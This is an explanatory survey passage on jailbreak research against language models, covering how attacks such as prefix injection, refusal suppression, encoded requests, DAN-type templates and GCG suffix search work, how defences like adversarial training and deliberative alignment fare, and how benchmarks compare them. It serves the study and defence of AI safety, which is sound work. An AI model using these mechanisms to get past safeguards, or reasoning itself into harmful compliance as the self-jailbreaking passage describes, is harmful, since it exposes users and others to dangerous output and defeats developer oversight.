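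WildTeaming, a project led by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, looks for jailbreak tactics in ordinary conversations instead of starting from complete templates. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes how the team searched two large public collections of chatbot logs for prompts that a moderation tool had flagged, then kept about 16,850 that drew harmful replies from a lightly safety-trained model. The team read about 200 of these and named 35 tactics. GPT-4 then separated the plain request from the tactics in every prompt and added new tactics to the list, such as opening with a content warning or presenting the harm as a joke.

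After merging duplicates, the team had about 5,700 tactics from the logs, compared with 510 from 666 of the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected. The logs supplied 25 times as many prompts, which explains at least part of the difference.

WildTeaming attacks a model by picking several tactics and having a language model use them to rewrite a direct request. It discards any rewrite that drifts off topic or loses the harmful content. It succeeded on 79.9% of 159 HarmBench requests with GPT-4 and 93.1% with Vicuna, as judged by a classifier that checked whether the reply sufficiently provided the harmful information requested. An earlier method, PAIR, in which a language model revises a prompt in response to the target's replies, did about equally well (78.6% and 94.3%).

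The methods differed more in the variety of attacks they found. The team measured how often each method could find one, two, three, four and five distinct attacks for the same request within 30 tries, and averaged the five rates. On Vicuna, WildTeaming scored 88.1% and PAIR 59.5%. AutoDAN, a program that evolves human-written templates, scored 19.4%, because it usually found one attack and then produced near copies of it. A method that keeps finding the same weakness is of limited use to a developer who wants to know what to fix.

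### Why wording gets patched and mechanisms survive

A template that spreads widely also reaches the developer, who can train the model on it or build a detector for it. Knowing this, members of one Discord group asked each other not to post their prompts on public platforms, and the prompts took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of patching by running the same 55 templates on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average template succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The best template fell from 99.8% to 47.7%. Direct requests succeeded about 41% of the time on all three versions, so by November the average public template worked less often than simply asking.

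The November version also refused when the researchers put "what is the result of 1 + 1" into templates that had stopped working, so it was evidently reacting to the template rather than the question. The refusals may have come from a filter, in which case the improvement may not be due to built-in safety.

This defence was sensitive to wording. When the researchers paraphrased the templates or added typing errors, the best template's success rate recovered to between 51.7% and 85.7%, depending on the method. Improving on the original usually took fewer than ten attempts. The average template recovered less, reaching 38.8% with the most successful method, slightly below the rate for direct requests.

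A developer can instead train a model to resist the underlying tactics, using many differently worded examples of them. The WildTeaming team did this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, adding various kinds of safety examples to ordinary training data. They then tested the resulting models on direct requests from HarmBench, on DAN-type templates, and on harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks.

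| Safety examples in training | Success of direct requests | Success of DAN-type templates | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Both kinds, harmful and harmless | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Both kinds, harmful only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

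Training on direct requests almost eliminated compliance with them but left the model open to templates. Adding disguised examples removed much of that weakness, even though the team generated them from tactics mined from chat logs rather than copying them from the DAN collection. The logs probably contained some DAN-like prompts, however, so the test templates were not wholly unfamiliar. Without harmless examples in its training, the model refused more than half of the harmless lookalikes, a fault much like the November GPT-3.5's refusal to add 1 and 1. Blocking one famous paragraph affects users very little, but a developer who trains against role play in general has to preserve its many legitimate uses.

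Timm and colleagues expected providers to have patched exact public prompts by 2026, so they mostly took the underlying mechanisms from public sources and wrote new text around them. In July 2026, none of the 1,500 templates they built produced a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. New forms of disguise continue to appear. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by writing prompts in elaborate verse. That figure doesn't measure how often the approach succeeded on each system.

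## Why safety training failed on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023

Reddit users revised DAN by trial and error. In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues proposed two general reasons why jailbreak prompts work and tested each by building new attacks from it. They ran the attacks in April and May 2023 on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo.

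### How the test worked

The attacker in this study can only send messages through a chat window, and can't see the weights or training data, change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or invent earlier turns of the conversation. The attacker may reword a prompt after seeing the reply, but most of the attacks didn't need this.

The main test used 32 harmful requests. Half were the examples OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4, and the researchers adapted the other half from Anthropic's crowdworker transcripts. Both companies had used such material in their safety work, so the models should have been well prepared to refuse these requests. For a second test, the researchers had GPT-4 write 500 more, then removed near-duplicates and any that GPT-4 or Claude would answer when asked plainly, which left 317. They didn't look at this second set until they had collected the results,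 so they couldn't have tailored the attacks to it.

The researchers read every reply and gave it one of three labels. "Good Bot" meant a refusal, and "Bad Bot" meant a harmful reply on the topic of the request. "Unclear" covered everything else, such as instructions for a bath bomb in reply to a question about a bomb. Only "Bad Bot" replies counted as successful jailbreaks. The "Unclear" label matters most for encoded requests, which often produce confused replies. The researchers did not grade accuracy or detail, so a harmful reply could count as a success even if it was wrong.

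### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives rarely conflict in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for when a prompt makes the first two conflict with the third.

Their simplest example is prefix injection, in which the attacker tells the model to open its reply with a sentence of cheerful agreement. Take the toy model that refuses to explain how to make pancakes:

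1. The instruction about the opening is harmless in itself, and the model's training discourages it from ignoring harmless instructions. It therefore writes the cheerful sentence.
2. The model produces text one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it, including the model's own words.
3. In the text used for pretraining, people rarely agree enthusiastically and then refuse. A recipe is now the more likely continuation.

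The effect on the success rate is easy to calculate:

P(recipe) ≥ P(opening) × P(recipe | opening)

Suppose the toy model answers only 2% of direct requests with a recipe. If it follows the instruction about how to open its reply 60% of the time, and then gives a recipe in 90% of those cases, the attack succeeds at least 54% of the time. Many optimised suffixes exploit the same dependence on the first few words of the reply.

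In refusal suppression, the attacker tells the model not to use apologies, disclaimers or several words that commonly appear in refusals. This makes the model less likely to open with the usual words of a refusal, and once it has begun to answer, it tends to continue. A related attack, style injection, imposes rules that the model's formally worded refusals would break, such as a limit on word length.

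Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of these instructions mattered by replacing the agreeing sentence with a plain greeting and turning the rules against refusing into suggestions to consider apologising or adding a disclaimer. The table shows the share of the 32 requests answered with each version.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
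| Agreeing opening | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Neutral opening | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Rules against refusing | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Inverted rules | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Inverting the rules removed the effect on all three models. The evidence about the opening is less complete. On GPT-4, the neutral greeting cut successes from seven to two, a difference small enough that chance could explain part of it. On Claude, the agreeing opening never worked.

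### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety tuning does. A model can therefore learn to read an unusual format, and to follow instructions written in it, without seeing an example of a refusal in that format. Wei and colleagues use the term "mismatched generalisation" for this failure, in which the model's abilities extend to the new input but its refusals don't.

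Their main example is Base64, which Mistral 7B could not interpret in Maddula's tests. If the toy model has learned to decode Base64, it may answer an encoded question about pancakes because its safety tuning included breakfast questions only in plain English. The same reasoning applies to simple ciphers, sensitive words split into pieces, and requests buried among unrelated tasks.

Encoding both the request and the reply worked much better on GPT-4 than encoding either one alone. It succeeded on 34% of the requests, compared with 9% for encoding only the request and 6% for encoding only the reply. The researchers concluded that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply, but the gap between those two is a single request out of 32, and on Claude it was one request in the opposite direction.

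Wei and colleagues suggest that an encoded reply helps a jailbreak because the part already written influences whether the model goes on to refuse. An agreeing opening works the same way, so the two mechanisms overlap. They had no access to the companies' training data and acknowledge that their confirmation of both mechanisms is indirect. Later work on open-weight models was able to look inside the network.

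*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) keeps both mechanisms and adds a third, lack of robustness. In this case, safety tuning covers the kind of request, but with too few examples for the model to keep refusing when an attacker slightly alters the input.

### Which attacks worked

The next table shows results for the same 32 requests. Each combination adds to the one above it.

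| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request hidden among unrelated tasks | 44% | 47% | 25% |
| Request for an encyclopedia article on the topic | 38% | 0% | 3% |
| Sensitive words split into pieces | 34% | 59% | 9% |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Request in ROT13, a letter-substitution cipher | 16% | 3% | 6% |
| Agreeing opening, rules against refusing and Base64 | 56% | 66% | 0% |
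| The same, plus style rules | 69% | 84% | 3% |
| The same, plus website content and formatting rules | 94% | 81% | 3% |

Combining weak attacks produced strong ones. On GPT-4, the three parts of the simplest combination succeeded 22%, 25% and 34% of the time when used alone. If those successes were independent, an attacker who tried all three separately would succeed at least once on 61% of the requests, slightly more than the combined prompt's 56%. The same calculation for Claude gives 48%, but the combined prompt reached 66%, even though one of its parts never worked alone. So on Claude, at least, the parts seem to have strengthened each other.

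Claude's training apparently defeated AIM and the other role-play attacks, but it did little against encoded requests.

The paper's 100% success rate on the curated requests counts a request as answered if any of 28 attacks got through. Its other headline figure, over 96% of all requests, counts a held-out request as answered if any of the three strongest attacks got through. The best single attack on each model succeeded on 93% of the 317 held-out requests for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude.

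All of these figures come from models that always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers allowed GPT-4 some randomness, the highest jailbreak success rate on the curated requests fell from 94% to an average of 84%, which is still very high for a prompt that works without adjustment to the request.

### Whether larger models solve the problem

Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger would fix neither weakness. Competing objectives, in their view, come from what developers train a model to do. They point to the method behind InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, which in simplified form maximises

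reward for the reply − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

The numbers β and γ set how much the second and third terms count. A refusal may earn a high reward and still score lower overall than another response if it is an unnatural continuation of the text. Adding parameters to the model doesn't remove this trade-off. The formula doesn't show how large the problem must be, though, because a developer could change β or γ or raise the reward for refusing.

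Mismatched generalisation might even get worse as models become more capable, since they can read more formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo offers some support for this, since it resisted the combined attacks because it couldn't understand them. At least 97% of its replies to them were "Unclear". But GPT-4 resisted role play better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The popular Evil Confidant template succeeded on 66% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and none with GPT-4. OpenAI had also given GPT-4 more safety training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

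Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the effect of model size more directly. They trained models from two families as classifiers, for example to detect spam, then searched for suffixes that made them give the wrong label. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth of its size. None of these classifiers had safety tuning. The researchers also tested suffixes on harmful requests to safety-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models, and the larger models were consistently better at resisting them.

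Howe and colleagues also trained classifiers on successful attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to improve, but if attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker still gained. That advantage shrank as models grew, so the researchers think defenders could eventually gain the advantage. Their evidence comes mostly from classifiers that are tiny by current standards.

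Other comparisons fit the view that size helps only alongside suitable training. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that, among small models, the larger ones tended to be more vulnerable to two sophisticated attacks (correlations of 0.44 and 0.50). *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found lower success rates on newer models. It also found that some smaller models resisted only because they couldn't follow complicated prompts, as GPT-3.5 Turbo had in 2023.

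Wei and colleagues' claim therefore holds up if it is read as a claim about scale alone. As a remedy, they propose "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64, for example, can't recognise a harmful request written in it. For built-in safety, parity would require a model to apply its rules to anything it can understand, including formats its developer never thought to cover.

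### Training a model to reason about the rules

One attempt at this came in December 2024. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Earlier safety tuning used written rules only to decide which example replies were good, and the model had to infer the rules from those examples. The new method teaches the rules themselves:

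1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model harmful and borderline requests together with the relevant rules, and collects its reasoning and answers. A second model that can see the rules filters out poor ones.
3. It removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the rules and apply them.
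4. It uses reinforcement learning, with the second model scoring the answers against the rules.

In principle, reasoning before answering addresses both of the 2023 weaknesses. The model can turn an encoded request into plain language before deciding whether to answer, and it considers the request before writing any opening the prompt demands. Wei and colleagues had noted that GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow the ROT13 cipher but that a later model might, which would give attackers another way in. In OpenAI's published example, o1 decoded a ROT13 request, identified it as an attempt to get round the rules and refused.

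OpenAI selected that example, but its test results are consistent with it. In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) reports that the model avoided unsafe output on 92% of a difficult set of harmful requests, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. It also answered slightly more harmless requests that sound dangerous (94% against 92.4%), so it wasn't just refusing more of everything. OpenAI found large improvements on jailbreak prompts too. However, the two models differ in more than their safety tuning, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from this method.

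Another weakness of the jailbreak results, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment*, is that people had designed the test attacks for models without this kind of training. Old attacks do become less effective. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested 50 requests on GPT-5.6 Sol and found that four known attacks had a 0% success rate, while a newer one still had some success.

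Changing only how much a model reasons is a better test of whether reasoning helps it resist attacks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, had 40 human red-teamers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort without telling them which level they faced. The red-teamers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to produce a violation at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between differed little, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The red-teamers still collected 20 working prompts at every level.

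In another experiment, extra reasoning made little difference. An attacking language model had up to 25 tries to obtain information related to a harmful request, and it usually succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. The attacker often removed any sign of harmful intent and asked for general information that OpenAI's rules allowed, but the judge compared the answer with the original request. The result may reflect the difficulty of writing rules for information with both good and bad uses more than a failure to apply them.

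Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more sceptical that reasoning makes models safer. They compared four open-weight reasoning models with reasoning switched on and off, using 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. The usual outcome was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. With reasoning on, three models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b became more likely to refuse both. No model improved on both kinds of request. The researchers could also predict most final decisions from the model's internal activity before any visible reasoning.

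These findings are compatible with those from o1-preview because Zaremba and colleagues' red-team exercise counted violations but not needless refusals. A model that refuses more often will look safer on that measure even if it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Reasoning can also weaken refusal. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after further training on ordinary mathematics or programming, models sometimes reasoned their way into answering harmful requests, for instance by assuming that the user had a good reason to ask. Developers therefore have to train the content of the reasoning. *STAR-1* (2025) does so with about 1,000 examples and a written policy for each of eight kinds of harm. Even then, the mismatch between what models can do and what safety training covers may persist. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning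 helps more when the training data resembles the components of an attack, and supports this with tests on models that read both images and text.

### Combined attacks on a reasoning model

Shida, Imai and Kansa (April 2026) asked in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* whether attacks that fail separately can succeed together against gpt-oss-20b. The model's safety tuning includes human feedback, deliberative alignment and training to rank the developer's instructions above the user's.

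The researchers' prompts used three elements. A table sets good and bad examples side by side, as if for teaching. A persona has the model act as an expert, such as a security specialist. A self-assessment task requires the model to rate its confidence in a fixed format. The researchers wrote ten requests for each of seven areas of harm, including malware, fraud and biological weapons, and judged the replies using both automated and human review.

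| Elements used | Areas of harm with a success | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Table and persona | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Persona and self-assessment | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Table and self-assessment | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The rise from 14.3% to 71.4% is less precise than it looks. The paper defines the attack success rate as a share of responses, but the reported rates match shares of areas. It doesn't say how many of an area's ten requests had to succeed. If one was enough, the share of requests answered could be far below 71.4%. The paper also gives no figure for direct requests.

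Shida and colleagues say that all three elements are ineffective alone, but they report a separate result only for the table. The self-assessment task might account for much of the effect by itself. The persona added nothing to the other two. Wei and colleagues' older experiment is better evidence that combinations matter, because they tested the parts of their simplest combination separately on the same 32 requests.

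The explanation is uncertain too. Shida and colleagues argue that several demands at once overload the model's reasoning and leave too little of it for safety. They didn't test whether an equally demanding but irrelevant task, such as a sum, had the same effect. They also present the result as support for mismatched generalisation, arguing that safety tuning covered each element but not the mixture. But they give an educational pretext as an example of competing objectives, and the table of good and bad examples is such a pretext, so either mechanism could have produced these results.

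## Direct requests, templates and optimised text compared on the same models

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because each team chooses its own requests, models and judge. Between 2023 and 2025, several teams tested different kinds of input on the same models under the same rules. Those models are now out of date, but the comparisons show how much an attack's benefit depends on the target's safety tuning. They also cover optimised suffixes, which people are unlikely to write by hand.

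### How a computer finds a suffix

Wei and colleagues told the model to open its reply with an agreeing sentence and relied on it to obey. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, had a computer search for whatever text made such an opening most likely. For the toy model that refuses to give breakfast recipes, the target opening might be "Sure, here is how to make pancakes". The search tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

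ℓ(g, s) = −log p(t | g, s)

Here g is the request, s is the suffix and t is the target opening. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, so p(t | g, s) is the product of those probabilities. Suppose the opening has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Their product is about 0.065 and the loss is 2.74. If another suffix raises the first probability to 0.5, the product becomes 0.324 and the loss falls to 1.13. In this example, most of the resistance is in the first token, because the rest of the sentence is likely once the model has begun to agree.

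A search that targeted only the word "Sure" could succeed even if the toy model then changed the subject, for example by explaining how to make tea. Zou and colleagues therefore included the request in the target opening. They did not specify the rest of the reply, because a request can have many good answers and some may be easier for the model to produce than others.

A suffix of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of about 32,000, can change in 640,000 ways even if only one token changes at a time. Testing them all in every round would take far too long. The search, known as Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, narrows them down using gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would affect the loss:

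1. It starts with 20 filler tokens.
2. For each position, it uses the gradients to shortlist 256 replacement tokens, 5,120 in total.
3. It picks 512 of these replacements at random, runs the model with each one and measures the exact loss.
4. It keeps the replacement with the lowest loss, then returns to step 2, for 500 rounds in all.

This comes to 256,000 trials per suffix. The attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradients. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish because the loss doesn't reward readable text.

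Zou and colleagues got better results when they optimised a suffix for many requests by starting with one and adding the next only when the current suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The search can also combine losses from several models, which is simplest when the models divide text into the same tokens, because the search can then add their gradients.

### Vicuna and Llama 2

Zou and colleagues wrote 500 harmful instructions and released them in a collection called AdvBench. They attacked Vicuna 7B, which had learned from ChatGPT conversations to refuse some requests, and Llama 2 7B, which Meta had safety-tuned through several rounds of manual red teaming. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to follow the instruction.

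| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, a separate suffix for each of 100 requests | 99% | 56% |
| GCG, one suffix, on the 25 requests used to find it | 100% | 88% |
| GCG, the same suffix on 100 new requests | 98% | 84% |
| AutoPrompt, one suffix on 100 new requests | 98% | 35% |

AutoPrompt, an older search, differs from GCG mainly in that it chooses one position in the suffix each round and tests replacements only there, while GCG considers every position. Considering every position made no difference on Vicuna, but on Llama 2 it raised the success rate from 35% to 84% with the same number of trials per round. Testing Llama 2 only with AutoPrompt would therefore have made the model seem much safer than it was.

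On Llama 2, one shared suffix also did better than separate suffixes for each request. This is surprising because a separate search has to satisfy only one request. A likely explanation, from later work with random search, is that a suffix that works on an easy request is a good starting point for a hard one.

### Why transfer is unreliable

The paper attracted wide attention because some suffixes also worked on commercial models with private weights. Zou and colleagues found the suffixes using two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on 388 new requests.

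| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request to begin with an agreeing phrase | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, the attacker gets four chances per request. The test on PaLM 2 was also easier for the attacker, because the researchers drew eight replies each time and counted a success if any was harmful. Even so, on every model except Claude 2, a single suffix clearly did better than a written instruction to agree. On Claude 2, the suffix succeeded on fewer than 2% of requests.

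Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's output may be why the suffixes transferred so well to OpenAI's models. Running the search for longer could make transfer worse. After about half the run, the success rate on other models began to drop even though the loss on the source models kept falling, which suggests that the search was overfitting to those source models. Joining three suffixes into one raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the input.

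Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the procedure on 13 open-weight models. They measured how much a suffix raised the success rate over the direct request, counting any decrease as zero. For each combination of source models, they found three suffixes using 25 varied AdvBench requests. A separate model, Llama Guard, judged the replies.

The suffixes had some effect when transferred to Guanaco 7B and MPT 7B, which had no preference-based safety training, but on average they had none on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B or Starling 7B beta. Suffixes found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 didn't work on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. Even suffixes found by attacking the 13-billion version raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points.

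Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the earlier results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They used more varied requests, a different judge and more safety-tuned targets. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer to safety-tuned models, not that none exist. An attacker who needs just one working suffix can run the search many times, but won't know which result to use without a way to test them on the target.

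More recent evidence comes from prompt injection, a related attack in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took suffixes that worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and tried them on seven other models. They succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time on most of the larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for suffixes made to work across tasks. These attacks redirect an agent and don't necessarily have to overcome a refusal, so the rates may not apply to jailbreak prompts. Meade and colleagues found a similar pattern of transfer within a model family but rarely beyond it, although they saw failures even within a family.

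### How HarmBench compared the attacks

HarmBench, released in February 2024, made it possible to compare direct requests, templates and suffixes under one set of rules. Mazeika and colleagues found that earlier papers had tested attacks in at least nine incompatible ways. They wrote 510 harmful requests and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences.

The 510 requests include 200 "standard" ones, which are self-contained instructions, and 100 "contextual" ones, which come with a supporting text. Another 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 110 come with an image. The researchers reserved 100 of the requests for developing attacks and defences, and asked others not to tune their methods on the rest.

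Each model wrote up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B model, agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. It counted a reply as a success if the model carried out the request or clearly tried to, so buggy code could still count. The success rates therefore measure willingness to comply rather than ability or the usefulness of the answers. For copyright requests, the judge checked whether the reply contained the protected text itself.

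The table below covers the 200 standard requests. Llama 2 7B had extensive safety tuning and Vicuna 7B had little. Zephyr 7B's developers trained it to be helpful but did not train it to avoid harmful output.

| Input | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.0% | 21.5% | 83.0% |
| Human-written templates, average | 0.1% | 47.5% | 83.4% |
| Template evolved for each request (AutoDAN) | 0.5% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
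| One GCG suffix for many requests | 20.0% | 85.2% | 82.7% |
| Separate GCG suffix for each request | 34.5% | 90.0% | 90.5% |

The human-written templates came from Shen and colleagues' collection, which includes DAN and similar prompts. They more than doubled the success rate on Vicuna but had almost no effect on Llama 2. Evolving the templates by computer made them about as effective as the best suffixes on Vicuna but still didn't help on Llama 2, where only the suffixes had much success.

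A single suffix used for many requests succeeded 20.0% of the time on Llama 2 7B in this test and 84% in the test by Zou and colleagues. Differences in the requests, the judge and luck in the search, among other things, could have contributed to the gap. AdvBench is repetitive, with only 58 distinct behaviours by Mazeika and colleagues' count, so the "new" AdvBench requests used to test a suffix are often variations on the ones used to find it. The gap is too large to treat either figure as a fixed property of the model.

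No attack worked well on every model, but every model was vulnerable to at least one. Size made little difference within a model family. Suffixes optimised separately for each request succeeded on 34.5%, 28.0% and 36.0% of standard requests for the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Differences between families were much larger, which suggests that training was the main cause. HarmBench's results for Claude and Gemini don't show how much of their resistance was built in, because the interfaces to those models included filters that the researchers couldn't switch off.

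### What a template adds

The benefit of a template is the difference between two success rates:

gain = ASR(template) − ASR(direct)

For the human-written templates, the gain was 0.1 percentage points on Llama 2 7B, 26.0 on Vicuna 7B and 0.4 on Zephyr 7B. It was small on both the most and the least safety-tuned of the three, for different reasons. Let d be the share of direct requests that a model answers. Let u be the share of refused requests that the template unlocks, and b the share of answered requests that it spoils, for instance by confusing the model. Then

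gain = (1 − d) × u − d × b

Zephyr answered 83% of direct requests, so templates could have added at most 17 points. They could add similarly little for Dolly in the tests by Shen and colleagues. Llama 2 answered none of the direct requests, so a template could have added up to 100 points, but the average template unlocked only about one request in a thousand. Vicuna refused 78.5% of direct requests, but its refusals were easy to overcome. Templates raised the share it answered by 26.0 points, so they must have unlocked at least 33% of the requests it had refused.

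The gain from using a template can also vary on a single model. Vicuna answered 52.0% of Mazeika and colleagues' contextual requests directly and 60.4% with a template, so the gain fell from 26.0 points to 8.4. These requests were also harder to answer using Google. In a small test, one of the researchers searched for ten minutes per request and found answers to none of 20 contextual requests, compared with half of the AdvBench requests.

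A template can make an attack less likely to succeed. OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 35.0% of standard requests when asked directly but only 2.7% when they were inside a template, so at least 92% of the requests it answered directly must have failed inside a template. Shen and colleagues also found that templates lowered the success rate on the November version of GPT-3.5.

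The average template did little against Llama 2, but other models that refuse most direct requests can still answer many of them when a template is used. Qwen 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, answered only 8.5% of standard requests when asked directly, but 42.2% with a template. Llama 2 70B answered none either way. Qwen's safety training may have covered only plain requests, which left a similar gap in the WildTeaming experiments. The averages also don't show how well the strongest templates work, and an attacker who can test a model would choose those.

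### Training a model against the search

HarmBench's developers also tried to build a model that could resist suffixes. Their method, R2D2, starts from the Mistral 7B base model and keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests with suffixes. At each of 500 training steps, it takes eight of them, runs five rounds of GCG to make their suffixes more effective against the current model, and then adjusts the model's weights to reduce

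−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + ordinary training loss

Here x is a request with its suffix, t is the agreeing opening the attacker wants, and r is a fixed refusal. The first term makes agreement less likely, and the second makes refusal more likely. The third uses ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Keeping a pool of suffixes saves time because a full search for one took about 20 minutes.

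Mazeika and colleagues compared the R2D2 model with Zephyr 7B, which started from the same base model. On standard requests, separate GCG suffixes succeeded 90.5% of the time on Zephyr and never on R2D2. The success rate of human-written templates fell from 83.4% on Zephyr to 5.2% on R2D2, even though R2D2's training didn't include them. But PAIR, which uses a language model to revise a prompt based on the target's replies, still succeeded 57.5% of the time on R2D2, and TAP, a branching version of PAIR, succeeded 76.5% of the time. R2D2 also scored somewhat lower on a test of conversational ability, with 6.0 against 6.5 for a comparable Mistral model.

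This defence therefore worked very well against the attack used in training and much less well against attacks written in ordinary language. Direct requests succeeded only 1.0% of the time, so the model would have looked almost perfectly safe to a developer who tested only direct requests and suffixes.

### Templates, filters and tuning methods

In their 2025 comparison of 17 attacks on nine models, Chu and colleagues also tested the attacks against eight defences. The attacks they call "heuristic-based" could reach high success rates, though these figures are inflated because some of the test questions were harmless. The defences stopped these attacks easily.

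AutoDAN and LLM-Fuzzer start from human-written templates and use heuristic search, which keeps changes that seem to help but may not find the best solution. Such methods tend to produce long prompts that share much of their wording, which is probably why they are easy to filter. If a template has 555 tokens, the average length in the collection by Shen and colleagues, and the request has 15, about 97% of the prompt stays the same whatever the attacker asks. A detector can learn to recognise the template without analysing the request. An attack that works well against built-in safety can therefore work poorly against a complete product that also filters prompts, so testing it against only one of them gives a misleading result.

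Developers can train models to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example replies, or through preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies. Preference training can use reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method that doesn't need a separate model to score the replies. Meade and colleagues found that models with only supervised fine-tuning could look safe and still be easy to attack. One model they trained on Llama 2's replies gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of direct requests on average, compared with 0.0% for Llama 2 itself. GCG found working suffixes in fewer steps on models with only supervised fine-tuning, and the suffixes usually also worked on new requests.

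At IBM, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, tested seven open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters on 520 AdvBench requests. They could switch three parts of the prompt on or off:

- a system prompt that told the model to be cautious and harmless
- an instruction to begin with an agreeing phrase if it knew the answer, and otherwise to say that it didn't know
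- an attack, such as a suffix, Base64 encoding or a template resembling emotional blackmail

A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as a success. The table shows the effect of the instruction when the prompt also included the cautious system prompt and a suffix. The researchers found the suffixes with a search that needed no access to the weights.

| Model | Main safety-relevant training | With the instruction | Without it |
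|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr SFT | Supervised fine-tuning | 95% | 54% |
| Vicuna 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 30% | 9% |
| Zephyr DPO | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 19% | 33% |
| Llama 2 7B | Supervised fine-tuning, then human feedback | 10% | 1% |
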